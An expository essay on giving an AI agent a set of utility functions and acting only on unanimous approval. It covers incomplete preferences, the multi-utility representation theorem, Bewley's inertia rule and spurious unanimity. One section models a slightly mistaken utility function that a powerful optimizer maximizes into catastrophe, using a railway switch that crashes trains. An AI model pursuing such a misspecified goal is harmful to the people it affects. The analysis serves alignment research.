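# Representing AI goals as sets of utility functions and choosing by unanimity

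## Single utility functions, and the proposal to use several

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe what a person wants, and most theoretical work on artificial intelligence uses them to describe an AI's goal. The agent usually has one utility function and picks the action that scores highest on it. A less common proposal gives the agent several utility functions, called a *utility set*, and lets it make a change only if the change scores higher than leaving things as they are on every function in the set. This rule comes from the economist Truman Bewley's theory of choice under uncertainty.

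### Expected utility and its axioms

Actions rarely have certain outcomes, so an agent has to rank gambles as well as prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a lottery with a 50 percent chance of $100, a 30 percent chance of $300 and a 20 percent chance of $200. Suppose a woman's utility function assigns 0 to $100, 46 to $170, 60 to $200 and 100 to $300. The lottery's expected utility is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 42. A sure $170 has a utility of 46, so she should choose it over the lottery, even though the lottery pays $180 on average. Her utilities matter only for the rankings they produce, and doubling them all or adding ten to each would change none of those rankings, and so none of her choices.

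Why should anyone's wants fit such a scheme? In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries fit it exactly when they obey a few axioms. In plain words:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No prize is infinitely better than another.
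- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with A among its prizes to the same gamble with B in A's place.

The proposal to use several functions gives up completeness and keeps the rest.

### Doubts about completeness

Completeness has had doubters from the start. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves conceded that it might be "more realistic" to allow for a person who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor call them equally desirable. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory without the assumption. He thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms because, although several of them misdescribe real people, this one is also hard to accept as an ideal.

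*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) gives a medical example. One treatment is expected to give a patient 20 more years at 70 percent quality of life, and another 15 years at 90 percent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, so a planner who uses that formula would choose the first. But the patient may have no settled view of how many years a given loss of quality is worth, in which case the formula assigns her a preference she doesn't have.

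Many philosophers agree that rationality does not require completeness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports, they think rationality constrains only the judgements a person actually makes, and she need not make one about every pair of options. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, add that it should be possible to fill the gaps without violating transitivity or any other requirement. Filling the gaps in this way is called a *completion*. A finite utility set meets this condition because a weighted average of its functions, with positive weight on each, ranks every pair of options and preserves every ranking the functions share.

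### "Equally good" and "unranked"

A person who cannot choose between two options may not find them equally good, and the small-improvement test can show this. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, illustrates it with dessert. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream makes the pie taste better than it did plain, yet you may still find it neither better nor worse than the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally good, any improvement to the pie would have put it ahead. The cream did not, so they were not equally good. Philosophers have used versions of this test since the 1970s, and Leonard Savage used a similar one in 1954 to tell preference from indifference.

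Two utility functions can reproduce this pattern, but a single function can't. Suppose the first function scores the pie 5 and the sorbet 3, the second scores the pie 3 and the sorbet 5, and cream adds half a point to the pie on both. The pie with cream then scores 5.5 and 3.5, so it beats the plain pie on both functions. It still beats the sorbet on the first function and loses on the second, so those two remain unranked. Enough cream to raise the pie's scores to 8 and 6 would make it beat the sorbet on both. With a single function, if neither dessert beats the other, their scores must be equal, so adding any amount of cream would make the pie score higher than the sorbet.

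The standard way to give an AI system several objectives is to weight them and add them into one score, as a self-driving car's planner does with safety, comfort and progress. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that such a system can represent preferences and ties but not an unranked pair of options. Wang's main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. A slightly greater contribution to the war effort would not have decided it for him, as it would have if the two options had been tied.

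Wang also objects to a method engineers sometimes use, which skips the weights and keeps every option that no alternative beats on all objectives at once. This leaves far too much unranked. For example, it keeps both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because eating the cake scores higher on the objective of having cake. A utility set avoids this problem only if each function scores the whole outcome, with all the objectives already traded off in some defensible way. No defensible trade-off favours the cake, so every function then ranks preventing the Holocaust higher. The functions differ only where defensible trade-offs differ.

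### The danger of one wrong function

The argument so far has been about human preferences. The AI safety argument starts from the risk that people will write down, or train into a machine, a utility function that is nearly right, and that a powerful agent will then maximize it.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models an agent whose utility function imperfectly matches human values. A world has a finite number of states, and people score each between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the agent's function differs from theirs on at most some fraction of the states. The agent shifts probability towards the states that score highest on its own function, and its power determines how far. A function is catastrophic if the expected human score always falls to the lowest available value as the agent's power grows without limit.

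The theorem implies that if people rate no state as a perfect 1, any guarantee loose enough to allow an error on even one state also allows a catastrophic function. If people do rate some states as perfect, the guarantee can be a little looser, because a function is then catastrophic only if it underrates every perfect state as well as overrating a terrible one. For worlds that vary continuously, no guarantee of this kind rules out catastrophic functions, however little disagreement it permits.

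Their illustration is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches.

| Setting | Human score | Mistaken function |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Three of the four scores are exactly right. One of the optimizers that Cross and colleagues consider multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(*k* × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, where *k* measures the agent's power. If all four settings start out equally likely, the expected human score is 0.5 when *k* is 0, about 0.26 when *k* is 10, and below 0.01 when *k* is 50. An agent with this function does moderate harm when it is weak and reliably crashes the trains when it is strong.

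These theorems are about what a guarantee fails to rule out. They don't give the probability that training would produce the function in the right-hand column, so a reader can accept all of the mathematics and still think such errors are rare. But nobody has a method for showing that a trained function is free of them, and the damage from such an error grows with the agent's power.

### Acting only on unanimous approval

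Under the proposal, the railway agent has both columns as its goal and isn't told which is right. It follows the *unanimity rule*, under which option A is better than option B only if every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B, and at least one gives A a higher expected utility. It also follows an *inertia rule*, under which it leaves the *status quo*, meaning what happens if it does nothing, only for an option that is better in this sense.

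Suppose train 2 is currently set to turn. Sending both trains straight raises the score from 0.7 to 0.9 on both functions, so the agent throws the switch. The crash would raise the score from 0.7 to 1.0 on the mistaken function but lower it to 0 on the other. Because the functions disagree, the crash and the status quo are unranked, so the agent avoids causing the crash without needing to know which function is mistaken.

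The example is favorable to the proposal. If both functions overrated the crash, unanimity would allow it. A third function that wrongly scored the straight run at 0.6 would keep train 2 on its slow detour permanently. Adding functions makes unanimity less likely to approve a bad option but more likely to block a good one.

### Two readings of the set

The functions in the set can be interpreted in two ways, and much of the later argument depends on which interpretation a writer has in mind.

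On the first reading, exactly one utility function is correct. A human knows it, or at least has it, and the set lists the agent's hypotheses about it. *Assistance games* follow this reading. They are models in which a robot tries to maximize a person's utility function without having been told what it is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) begins with such a game. The robot learns from the person's stated preferences and can then carry out a new action, do nothing, or leave the decision to her. It also assigns probabilities to the candidate functions, which a utility set alone does not include. On this reading, the functions in the set disagree because the agent doesn't know which one is correct. Further evidence can shrink the set, and asking the human makes sense because she has the answer.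 If the agent stays put when the correct function favours moving, the human has really lost something.

On the second reading, the goal is the whole set and no single function in it is correct, so there is no missing fact for the agent to learn about which function to prefer. Asking the human may not help, because she may only be able to say that neither option is better. Some work on the shutdown problem, the problem of building useful agents that neither resist nor seek shutdown, relies on options being unranked in this sense.

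Later in the same paper, Benavoli and colleagues consider this possibility, in which the person herself has more than one utility function. In one of their examples, an option labelled 6.8 scores 9.47 and 3.05 on her two functions, and an option labelled 2.8 scores 7.25 and 1.79. She picks 6.8 because it scores higher on both. A third option, 5.2, scores 9.10 and 8.88, which is slightly worse than 6.8 on the first function and much better on the second, so she declines to rank those two. If an interviewer made her choose anyway, she might weight the two functions. She would then pick 6.8 if she put more than about 94 percent of the weight on the first function, and 5.2 otherwise. If her weights varied around that point from day to day, her answers would vary too.

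An observer who assumes a single function will read those reversals as sloppiness. Benavoli and colleagues think current practice encourages this error, because developers who train language models on human judgements generally make people choose between two answers without letting them say that the two are incomparable. They propose allowing that response and having the robot compare options only by dominance, much as the unanimity rule does. Where neither option dominates, "no action is taken". The robot in this version is still uncertain about which functions the person has, so the two readings are compatible, since a correct set may exist without the agent knowing it.

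Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. He instead explored partially ordered preferences, which leave some pairs unranked, and probability distributions over complete rankings. Partially ordered preferences fit a set of utility functions that is itself the goal, while probability distributions fit a set of hypotheses about the goal.

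### Are human values themselves incomplete?

The second reading is most appealing if human values themselves leave some options unranked, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They describe a person who can either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The two lives may be good and bad in such different ways that it makes no sense to call either one better. They also cite two experimental studies, from 2019 and 2023, as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. They conclude that a utility function at best approximates a person's preferences, and they suggest vector-valued or interval-valued scores as alternatives.

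The philosopher Ruth Chang reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. In hard choices, she argues, the options are comparable but *on a par*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. In her chapter *Human in the Loop!* she criticizes current AI design because it does not allow for such choices, and she proposes machines that recognize them and bring in a human. She would not be satisfied with a utility set as it stands, because the unanimity rule treats options on a par the same way as incomparable ones. Tossing a coin, she says, would be permissible between truly incomparable options but never between options on a par. Wang agrees that hard choices are real but finds Chang too vague about which AI systems she means and what goes wrong in them.

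Some philosophers disagree, holding that in a hard choice one option is always better or the two are equal, and we just cannot tell which is the case. If they are right, the second reading has no basis in human values, and every gap reflects missing knowledge. Chang replies that you are the authority on what tastes better to you right now, so missing information cannot explain the dessert case. That seems right for desserts, but her extension of the argument to careers and wars is easier to dispute, since nobody has the same authority on which of two lives would go better.

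A designer can put off settling this dispute for a while, because an agent with a given set of utility functions and a given status quo follows the unanimity and inertia rules in the same way on either reading. The readings differ on whether the set should shrink as evidence comes in, and on whether inaction causes losses that a better-informed agent would have avoided.

A designer cannot put off asking whether the scheme is tractable, useful and safe. It is tractable if someone can specify or learn a suitable set of utility functions and a machine can compute what the set unanimously favours. It may not be useful, because the functions could disagree so often that the agent rarely acts. It may not be safe either, because the functions could agree and all be wrong.

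## What a set of utility functions can represent

A utility set is useful for specifying a goal only if it can express the goals a designer might want to give an agent, and it can express a great many of them. In 2004, three economists proved that any preferences satisfying the expected-utility axioms, except possibly completeness, can be represented by unanimity over some set of utility functions.

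### The theorem

*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) studies a person who compares lotteries over a set of prizes and may leave some pairs unranked. She counts every lottery as at least as good as itself, and her rankings satisfy transitivity and independence, with "at least as good as" in place of "prefers". They also satisfy a new form of continuity. If one sequence of lotteries approaches *p*, another approaches *q*, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then *p* is at least as good as *q*.

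The prizes must form a compact metric space, such as any finite list of prizes or all sums of money from $0 to $1 million.

By the theorem, her preferences satisfy independence and continuity if and only if there is a closed and convex set *U* of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries *p* and *q*,

*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if E_p(*u*) ≥ E_q(*u*) for every *u* in *U*.

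Here E_p(*u*) is the expected utility of lottery *p* under the function *u*. The formula is the unanimity rule, stated for "at least as good as" instead of "better than". By the theorem, a goal can be expressed as a utility set if and only if it satisfies the axioms, so a designer who uses a utility set has accepted the axioms.

Continuity needs this new wording because the usual version requires a gamble exactly as good as the middle of three options, and such a gamble may not exist when options can be unranked. In the dessert example, the two functions assign 3 and 5 to the sorbet, and 8 and 6 to the pie with plenty of cream. Suppose both assign 0 to going without dessert. A gamble that gives the pie with probability *a*, and otherwise nothing, then has expected utilities of 8*a* and 6*a*. It equals the sorbet on the first function when *a* is 0.375 and on the second when *a* is about 0.83,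 so no value of *a* makes them equal on both. For any probability between these two values, the gamble and the sorbet are unranked.

Even in this form, continuity excludes some goals. Suppose a designer wants an agent to minimize the chance of a disaster, and to consider cost only when two plans carry exactly the same chance. The agent must then choose an expensive plan over a cheap one if it is even slightly safer. Continuity requires the expensive plan to remain at least as good when the difference in risk shrinks to zero, but the designer's rule favors the cheap plan when the risks are equal. No set of utility functions can represent this rule exactly, though a set can approximate it if every function gives disasters a very large finite weight.

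The set can be infinite. If a person's only settled view about money is that more is better, *U* contains every increasing function of money. One lottery is then better than another if, for every amount, it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding that amount, and for some amount it gives a higher chance. Economists call this *first-order stochastic dominance*, and it was widely used long before the theorem.

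The idea of several utilities is also older than the theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" for people who cannot compare everything, but didn't develop it. Aumann looked instead for a single function that preserves every ranking a person does make. Dubra and colleagues show that under their axioms such a function always exists, even when *U* is infinite. But that function alone doesn't determine the person's preferences, because it also ranks the pairs she left unranked.

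### The geometry of approved changes

The proof can be pictured geometrically. Replacing one lottery with another shifts probability from some prizes to others. Independence and continuity imply that if a person approves a shift, she approves it from any starting lottery, and also approves larger and smaller shifts in the same direction. Transitivity then implies that she approves the combination of any two approved shifts. So the approved shifts form a *convex cone*, a set that contains the sum of any two of its members and every positive multiple of each.

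Suppose the three prizes are the sorbet, the plain pie and no dessert. The first function scores them 3, 5 and 0, and the second scores them 5, 3 and 0. The changes in the chances of sorbet and pie fully determine a shift, because the three changes must sum to zero. Each shift can therefore be drawn as an arrow in a plane. The arrows that score zero or above on one function fill one side of a straight line, and those that score zero or above on both fill a wedge.

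| Shift, in percentage points | First function | Second function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorbet +5, no dessert −5 | +0.15 | +0.25 | Better, inside the wedge |
| Sorbet +5, pie −3, no dessert −2 | 0 | +0.16 | Better, on one edge |
| Pie +5, sorbet −3, no dessert −2 | +0.16 | 0 | Better, on the other edge |
| Sorbet +5, pie −5 | −0.10 | +0.10 | Unranked, outside the wedge |

The harder half of the theorem reverses the table, starting from the wedge, which is a cone of approved shifts, and recovering the utility functions. Continuity ensures that the cone is closed, meaning that it includes its own edges. For any shift outside such a cone, a flat boundary through the tip (a straight line in this example) has the whole cone on one side and the shift on the other. Each such boundary corresponds to a utility function that scores every approved shift at zero or above and the outside shift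 below zero. The set we need contains every utility function that scores all approved shifts at zero or above. Approved shifts pass all of these functions by definition, and any other shift fails at least one, so unanimity over the set reproduces the person's preferences. With infinitely many prizes, the difficult step is proving that the cone is closed, and Dubra and colleagues need compactness for it.

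A person with complete preferences approves every shift or its reverse, so the wedge widens to a half-plane and a single utility function can represent those preferences. When the wedge is narrower, the person leaves more pairs unranked.

With three prizes, three utility functions are always enough to represent an agent's preferences, because any cone on a flat sheet has at most two straight edges. With four prizes, the arrows are in three dimensions, where a cone can be round like an ice-cream cone, and no finite list of functions reproduces a round cone. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, use an example of this kind, with four outcomes and a disc of utility functions. They also cite earlier work by Dubra and Ok, which identified an extra axiom that gives the cone flat sides, so that a finite list is enough. A designer who writes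 down five functions is therefore assuming more than the theorem's axioms, although a cone with enough flat sides can closely approximate a round one.

### Which sets give the same preferences

A set of utility functions can change in more ways than a single function can while still representing the same preferences. As with a single function, multiplying any function in the set by a positive number or adding a constant to it makes no difference. Adding a positively weighted sum of functions already in the set also makes no difference, because the sum preserves every ranking they share. The same is true of adding a limit of such sums.

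For a set *U* of bounded continuous functions, let ⟨*U*⟩ contain every sum of its members with nonnegative weights, plus any constant, and all limits of such sums. Dubra and colleagues prove that two such sets *U* and *V* give the same preferences if and only if ⟨*U*⟩ = ⟨*V*⟩. These operations are therefore the only way to change a set without changing the preferences it gives, and ⟨*U*⟩ is the largest set that gives the same preferences as *U*.

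In the dessert example, a third function that gives both the sorbet and the pie a score of 4 is the average of the first two, so adding it would not change any ranking. A function that scores the sorbet 1 and the pie 5 is not a positive combination of the first two. It gives the shift in the table's second row a score of −0.10, so adding it would narrow the wedge.

Under unanimity, the number of functions in a set is a poor measure of the agent's caution. Adding a hundred functions that are all mixtures of two already in the set blocks nothing that those two would allow, while adding one function that is not a mixture of them can block many options. The designer also does not need to put the functions on a common scale. A function that runs from 0 to a million counts for no more than one that runs from 0 to 1, although it would if the designer averaged them.

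### Larger spaces of options

The theorem covers compact prize spaces. Dubra and colleagues left open whether it also holds for lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes, drawn from an arbitrary set. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, showed that it holds if the set of prizes is countable, meaning that they could be listed one after another, even if the list never ended. For every uncountable set of prizes, some preferences satisfy the axioms but no set of utility functions represents them.

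McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, had already found the same divide in a more general setting. A *mixture space* is any collection whose members can be mixed in any proportion, such as lotteries or recipes for coffee with milk and sugar. Independence and a continuity axiom guarantee a utility set when the space has countably many dimensions. In every space with uncountably many, some preferences satisfy both axioms but have no utility set. A further axiom, *countable domination*, rules out such preferences. It requires a countable list of ranked pairs such that no ranked difference in value is infinitely greater than every difference on the list.

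These failures occur only when there are infinitely many outcomes, so they do not affect an agent that distinguishes only finitely many. Transitivity matters more in practice. Leonetti shows that representing the preferences of a person who keeps independence but drops both transitivity and continuity requires a family of sets of utility functions. Such a person considers *p* at least as good as *q* if each set in the family contains at least one function that scores *p* at least as high as *q*. This condition is much weaker than unanimity, and the person may consider *p* at least as good as *q*, and *q* at least as good as *r*, without considering *p* at least as good as *r*.

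### Bewley's sets of probabilities

The AI proposal takes its inertia rule from Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), but the idea of using a set of utility functions does not come from that paper. Bewley's decision maker has one utility function and a set of probability distributions. Bewley started with a standard theory in which people form their own probabilities, then removed completeness and added the inertia rule. He wanted to make rigorous the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they do not.

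The options in this theory are *acts*, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. "Carry an umbrella" is an act that leads to one outcome if it rains and another if it stays dry. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, restates Bewley's representation as follows. Act *f* is at least as good as act *g* if and only if

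Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)) ≥ Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*g*(*s*)) for every *p* in *P*,

where each sum runs over the states *s*, *u* is the one utility function, and *P* is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. These preferences remain transitive and satisfy independence and continuity. They also respect dominance, so an act that gives a better outcome in every state is better. And they are complete over outcomes that do not depend on the state, since only the probabilities are in doubt.

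Suppose a woman thinks the probability of an event is between 0.4 and 0.7. A bet that wins 1 if the event happens and loses 1 otherwise has an expected value between −0.2 and 0.4, and the opposite bet has one between −0.4 and 0.2, so she ranks neither bet above or below not betting. If not betting is her status quo, she refuses both. If the first bet paid 2 for a win, its expected value would be at least 0.2 for every probability in her range, and she would accept it. Someone with a single probability would refuse both sides of the even bet only if that probability were exactly 0.5.

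*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes Bewley's "indecisiveness in beliefs" from "indecisiveness in tastes", where the person has one probability distribution and several utility functions. A third model allows both kinds of indecisiveness. In the table, E_p[*u*(*f*)] stands for the sum on the left of Bewley's formula.

| Undecided about | Utilities | Probabilities | *f* is at least as good as *g* when |
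|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs (Bewley) | One, *u* | A set *P* | E_p[*u*(*f*)] ≥ E_p[*u*(*g*)] for every *p* in *P* |
| Tastes | A set *U* | One, *p* | E_p[*u*(*f*)] ≥ E_p[*u*(*g*)] for every *u* in *U* |
| Both | A set *U* | A set *P* | E_p[*u*(*f*)] ≥ E_p[*u*(*g*)] for every *u* in *U* and every *p* in *P* |

*Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences* gives axioms for models with several utilities and several probabilities, and obtains the other two models as special cases. The model in the last row pairs every utility function with every distribution. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) uses a finite version, in which *r* utility functions and *s* distributions give *r* × *s* pairs to check. A looser model would use only some of the pairs, for example by giving each utility function its own distribution. The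 cone picture still applies to that model, but unanimity over only some of the pairs can approve options it shouldn't.

### Spurious unanimity

Two people consider a bet on an event E. Person 1 gains 1 if E happens and loses 1 if it does not, and person 2 has the reverse stakes. Person 1 gives E a probability of 0.9 and person 2 gives it 0.1. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, so both want to bet. But if they shared any probability *p*, person 1 would expect 2*p* − 1 and person 2 would expect 1 − 2*p*. These sum to zero, so the two people could not both expect to gain.

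Mongin named such cases in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). Unanimity is spurious when people agree on what to do but disagree on the reasons. Mongin's main example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an outside organization no reason to fund the bridge, because their reasons contradict each other and the organization can't tell from those reasons whom to believe.

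*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a voting example with the same structure. Supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a rule requiring a two-thirds majority, because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it.

Mongin shows that in Savage's standard theory of subjective probability, two people who differ at all in their probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will spuriously agree about infinitely many pairs of acts. Such pairs can be constructed in the same way as the bet, by finding an event that one person thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not, and giving each person their preferred outcome in the case they expect.

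One can object to treating these agreements as defective. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades. In one, a woman who values an apple at two bananas swaps fruit with a man who values a banana at two apples. In the other, two people with a dollar each bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel, one giving it a probability of 2/3 and the other 1/3. The equations for the two trades are identical. Someone who regards subjective probabilities as only a way to represent a person's choices could say that the trades are equally good.

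Gilboa and his coauthors reply that tastes cannot be wrong, whereas two incompatible probabilities cannot both be right. People ask experts for probabilities and criticize each other's estimates, but they don't do this with a liking for apples. The reply is even stronger for an AI agent, because its predictions can be compared with what happens, but no observation of the oil market would show that a utility function was mistaken.

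Disagreement about probabilities can also be harmless. In another of their examples, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 0.9 chance of success, and an investor thinks the chance is 0.3. He invests $1 million, which he loses if the company fails, in return for half of a $10 million profit if it succeeds. His expected gain is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million on his own estimate and $4.4 million on hers. She risks nothing of her own. Both would still want the deal if they shared either estimate, so its appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

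### Keeping beliefs out of the utility set

Spurious unanimity of this kind cannot arise if the agent evaluates every utility function with the same probability distribution. In the betting example, both people's functions would use the same probability of E, so they could not both favour the bet, whatever that probability was. Spurious unanimity can arise if the set is built from whole evaluators, each with its own predictions and values. A designer might build such a set by copying several people's verdicts on which plans are better, or by training several models that each forecast a plan's results and score them in a single step. The agent could then act on a unanimous verdict that depends on at least one false forecast.

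A designer who does not trust any single distribution can keep several and pair each one with every utility function, as in the last row of the table of models. In the bet, person 1's utility function gives an expected utility of +0.8 if the probability is 0.9 and −0.8 if it is 0.1, so the agent does not approve. The start-up deal passes on all four pairs. But full pairing can block reasonable plans. If the computer scientist had put the chance of success at 0.1, the investor's utility function paired with that estimate would give an expected loss of $0.4 million, and the agent would not approve the deal.

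Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's own test would still allow that deal. Everyone must prefer the option on their own beliefs, and there must be at least one belief that would lead everyone involved to prefer it if they all held it. A probability of 0.3 meets the second condition for the deal, but no probability meets it for the oil bet. The test is less demanding than full pairing, which requires approval on every belief in the set. Gilboa and Samuelson later argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the definition might be too narrow for people who do not have a single probability distribution.

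Another approach combines the beliefs first. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) discuss two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. At exactly 85 percent, each man's expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so both prefer to fight. But if an observer averages their utilities, the duel scores −2 whoever wins, so no duel is better regardless of the observer's beliefs.

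One theorem extends a result by John Harsanyi to people with different beliefs. It requires society to respect unanimous indifference between two options only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. Society meets this requirement if and only if its utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with separate weights for each sum. A designer who wants a set of utility functions could pool the forecasts into one probability distribution in this way and keep the utility functions separate.

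Giving each evaluator a Bewley-style set of probabilities may respect everyone's doubts better, but it can limit whose utilities a planner can count while still following unanimous preferences. Nakamura reports a 2016 result by Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon that a planner whose own preferences fit Bewley's model may use only probabilities that belong to the belief sets of all the people whose utilities she gives positive weight. If no distribution belongs to every set, she has to ignore somebody. Nakamura finds that when people consider some distributions more plausible than others, and their utility functions are different enough, overlapping belief sets are no longer sufficient. The planner can then count everybody only if at least one distribution is among the most plausible for all of them.

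Even agreement on both utilities and probabilities can mislead when the evaluators hold different evidence. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) gives an example with three states, *r*, *s* and *t*, whose initial probabilities are 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. One act gives Ann and Bob 100 each in *r* and *t* and nothing in *s*, and another gives them 100 each only in *s*. Ann learns privately that the state is *r* or *s*, and Bob learns privately that it is *s* or *t*. Each now assigns a 96 percent chance to the first act yielding 100, so both prefer it. Yet their combined evidence leaves only *s*, where the first act yields nothing. Averaging their probabilities would not help, because the average is also 96 percent. An agent that collects forecasts from several sources therefore has to combine the evidence behind them before it applies its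 utility functions.

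## Unanimity compared with averaging and worst-case rules

Even with a single probability distribution, an agent with several utility functions has several expected utilities for each option and needs a rule for choosing. Two rules are more common than unanimity. *Averaging* picks the option with the highest mean expected utility. The *worst-case rule*, or maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Some engineers apply the worst-case rule to language models, rating each answer by its lowest score from several trained scoring networks.

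### One example, three rules

Suppose an agent has two utility functions, *u* and *v*, and can leave the status quo for any of three options.

| Option | *u* | *v* | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 7 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

Averaging picks c, because the gain of 7 on *u* outweighs the loss of 1 on *v*. The worst-case rule picks b. Unanimity ranks a and b above the status quo but leaves them unranked against each other, because a scores higher on *u* and b scores higher on *v*. It leaves c unranked against everything else in the table. Under unanimity with the inertia rule, the agent may move to a or b but not to c, and the rules so far don't determine which of the two it should take.

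### Arbitrary scales

Multiplying every score on *v* by 10 does not change how *v* ranks gambles, so the result is the same utility function in a smaller unit. Option a now scores 4 and 10, b scores 2 and 20, and c scores 7 and −10. The averages are 7, 11 and −1.5, so averaging switches from c to b. The lowest scores are 4, 2 and −10, so the worst-case rule switches from b to a. Unanimity gives the same results as before, because it compares scores on *v* only with other scores on *v*.

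Adding a constant to one function's scores can also change the worst-case choice. If we add 10 to the original scores on *v*, the lowest scores of a, b and c become 4, 2 and 7, and the worst-case rule picks c. A designer can avoid this by measuring each function's gain over a baseline such as the status quo, but each function's unit would still be arbitrary.

If the utility functions *u* and *v* represent two hypotheses about what a person wants, or the wants of two different people, the choices they predict don't determine how many units of *u* are worth one unit of *v*. Averaging and the worst-case rule both need that exchange rate, so someone has to supply it.

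One solution is to rescale each function so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1, but then an option that nobody would take can change the decision. In the original example, averaging the rescaled scores picks b, with 0.64 against 0.62 for a and 0.50 for c. Suppose a new option becomes available that scores 0 on *u* and −8 on *v*, which makes it worse than the status quo. It widens the range of *v*, which raises c's rescaled score on *v* from 0 to 0.7, and averaging now picks c. The designer could instead fix the scale with two reference outcomes chosen in advance, but then the choice of those outcomes sets the exchange rate between the functions.

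Because unanimity doesn't depend on how each utility function is scaled, it ignores how much is at stake. It would block an option that scored a million on *u* and −0.001 on *v*. If a designer thinks that exactly one of the functions is correct, gives each a 50 percent chance and trusts that their units are comparable, she should choose c, which has the highest expected score on the correct function. I think the case for unanimity is strongest when she has no good basis for assigning those probabilities or comparing the units.

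### Knightian uncertainty and the worst case

The worst-case rule can approve a change that unanimity blocks, although both rules look cautious and people often confuse them. Suppose the status quo scores 0 on utility function *u* and 4 on utility function *v*, and a new option scores 1 on *u* and 3 on *v*. The worst-case rule chooses the new option because the lowest score rises from 0 to 1, while unanimity blocks it because the score on *v* falls.

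In symbols, the worst-case rule counts lottery *p* as at least as good as lottery *q* when

min E_p(*u*) ≥ min E_q(*u*),

where each minimum runs over every function *u* in the set. Unanimity requires instead that

min [E_p(*u*) − E_q(*u*)] ≥ 0.

The worst-case rule compares two options by their lowest scores, which may come from different utility functions. Unanimity depends on the function under which switching from one option to the other does worst.

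The term "Knightian uncertainty" describes a situation, not a way of choosing, but people sometimes add to the confusion by using it as if it meant preparing for the worst. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* says only that maximin "might seem" appropriate in that situation.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg's urns show how the worst-case rule and Bewley's unanimity rule differ under the same Knightian uncertainty. One urn holds black and red balls in equal numbers, and the other holds them in an unknown mixture. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) reports that people tend to prefer betting on the known urn, whichever colour they bet on. Suppose a winning bet is worth 1. A bet on black is then worth 0.5 with the known urn and anything from 0 to 1 with the other, so an agent that follows the worst-case rule chooses the known urn. An agent that follows Bewley's rule finds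 the two bets unranked, and it keeps a ticket for the unknown urn if it already holds one.

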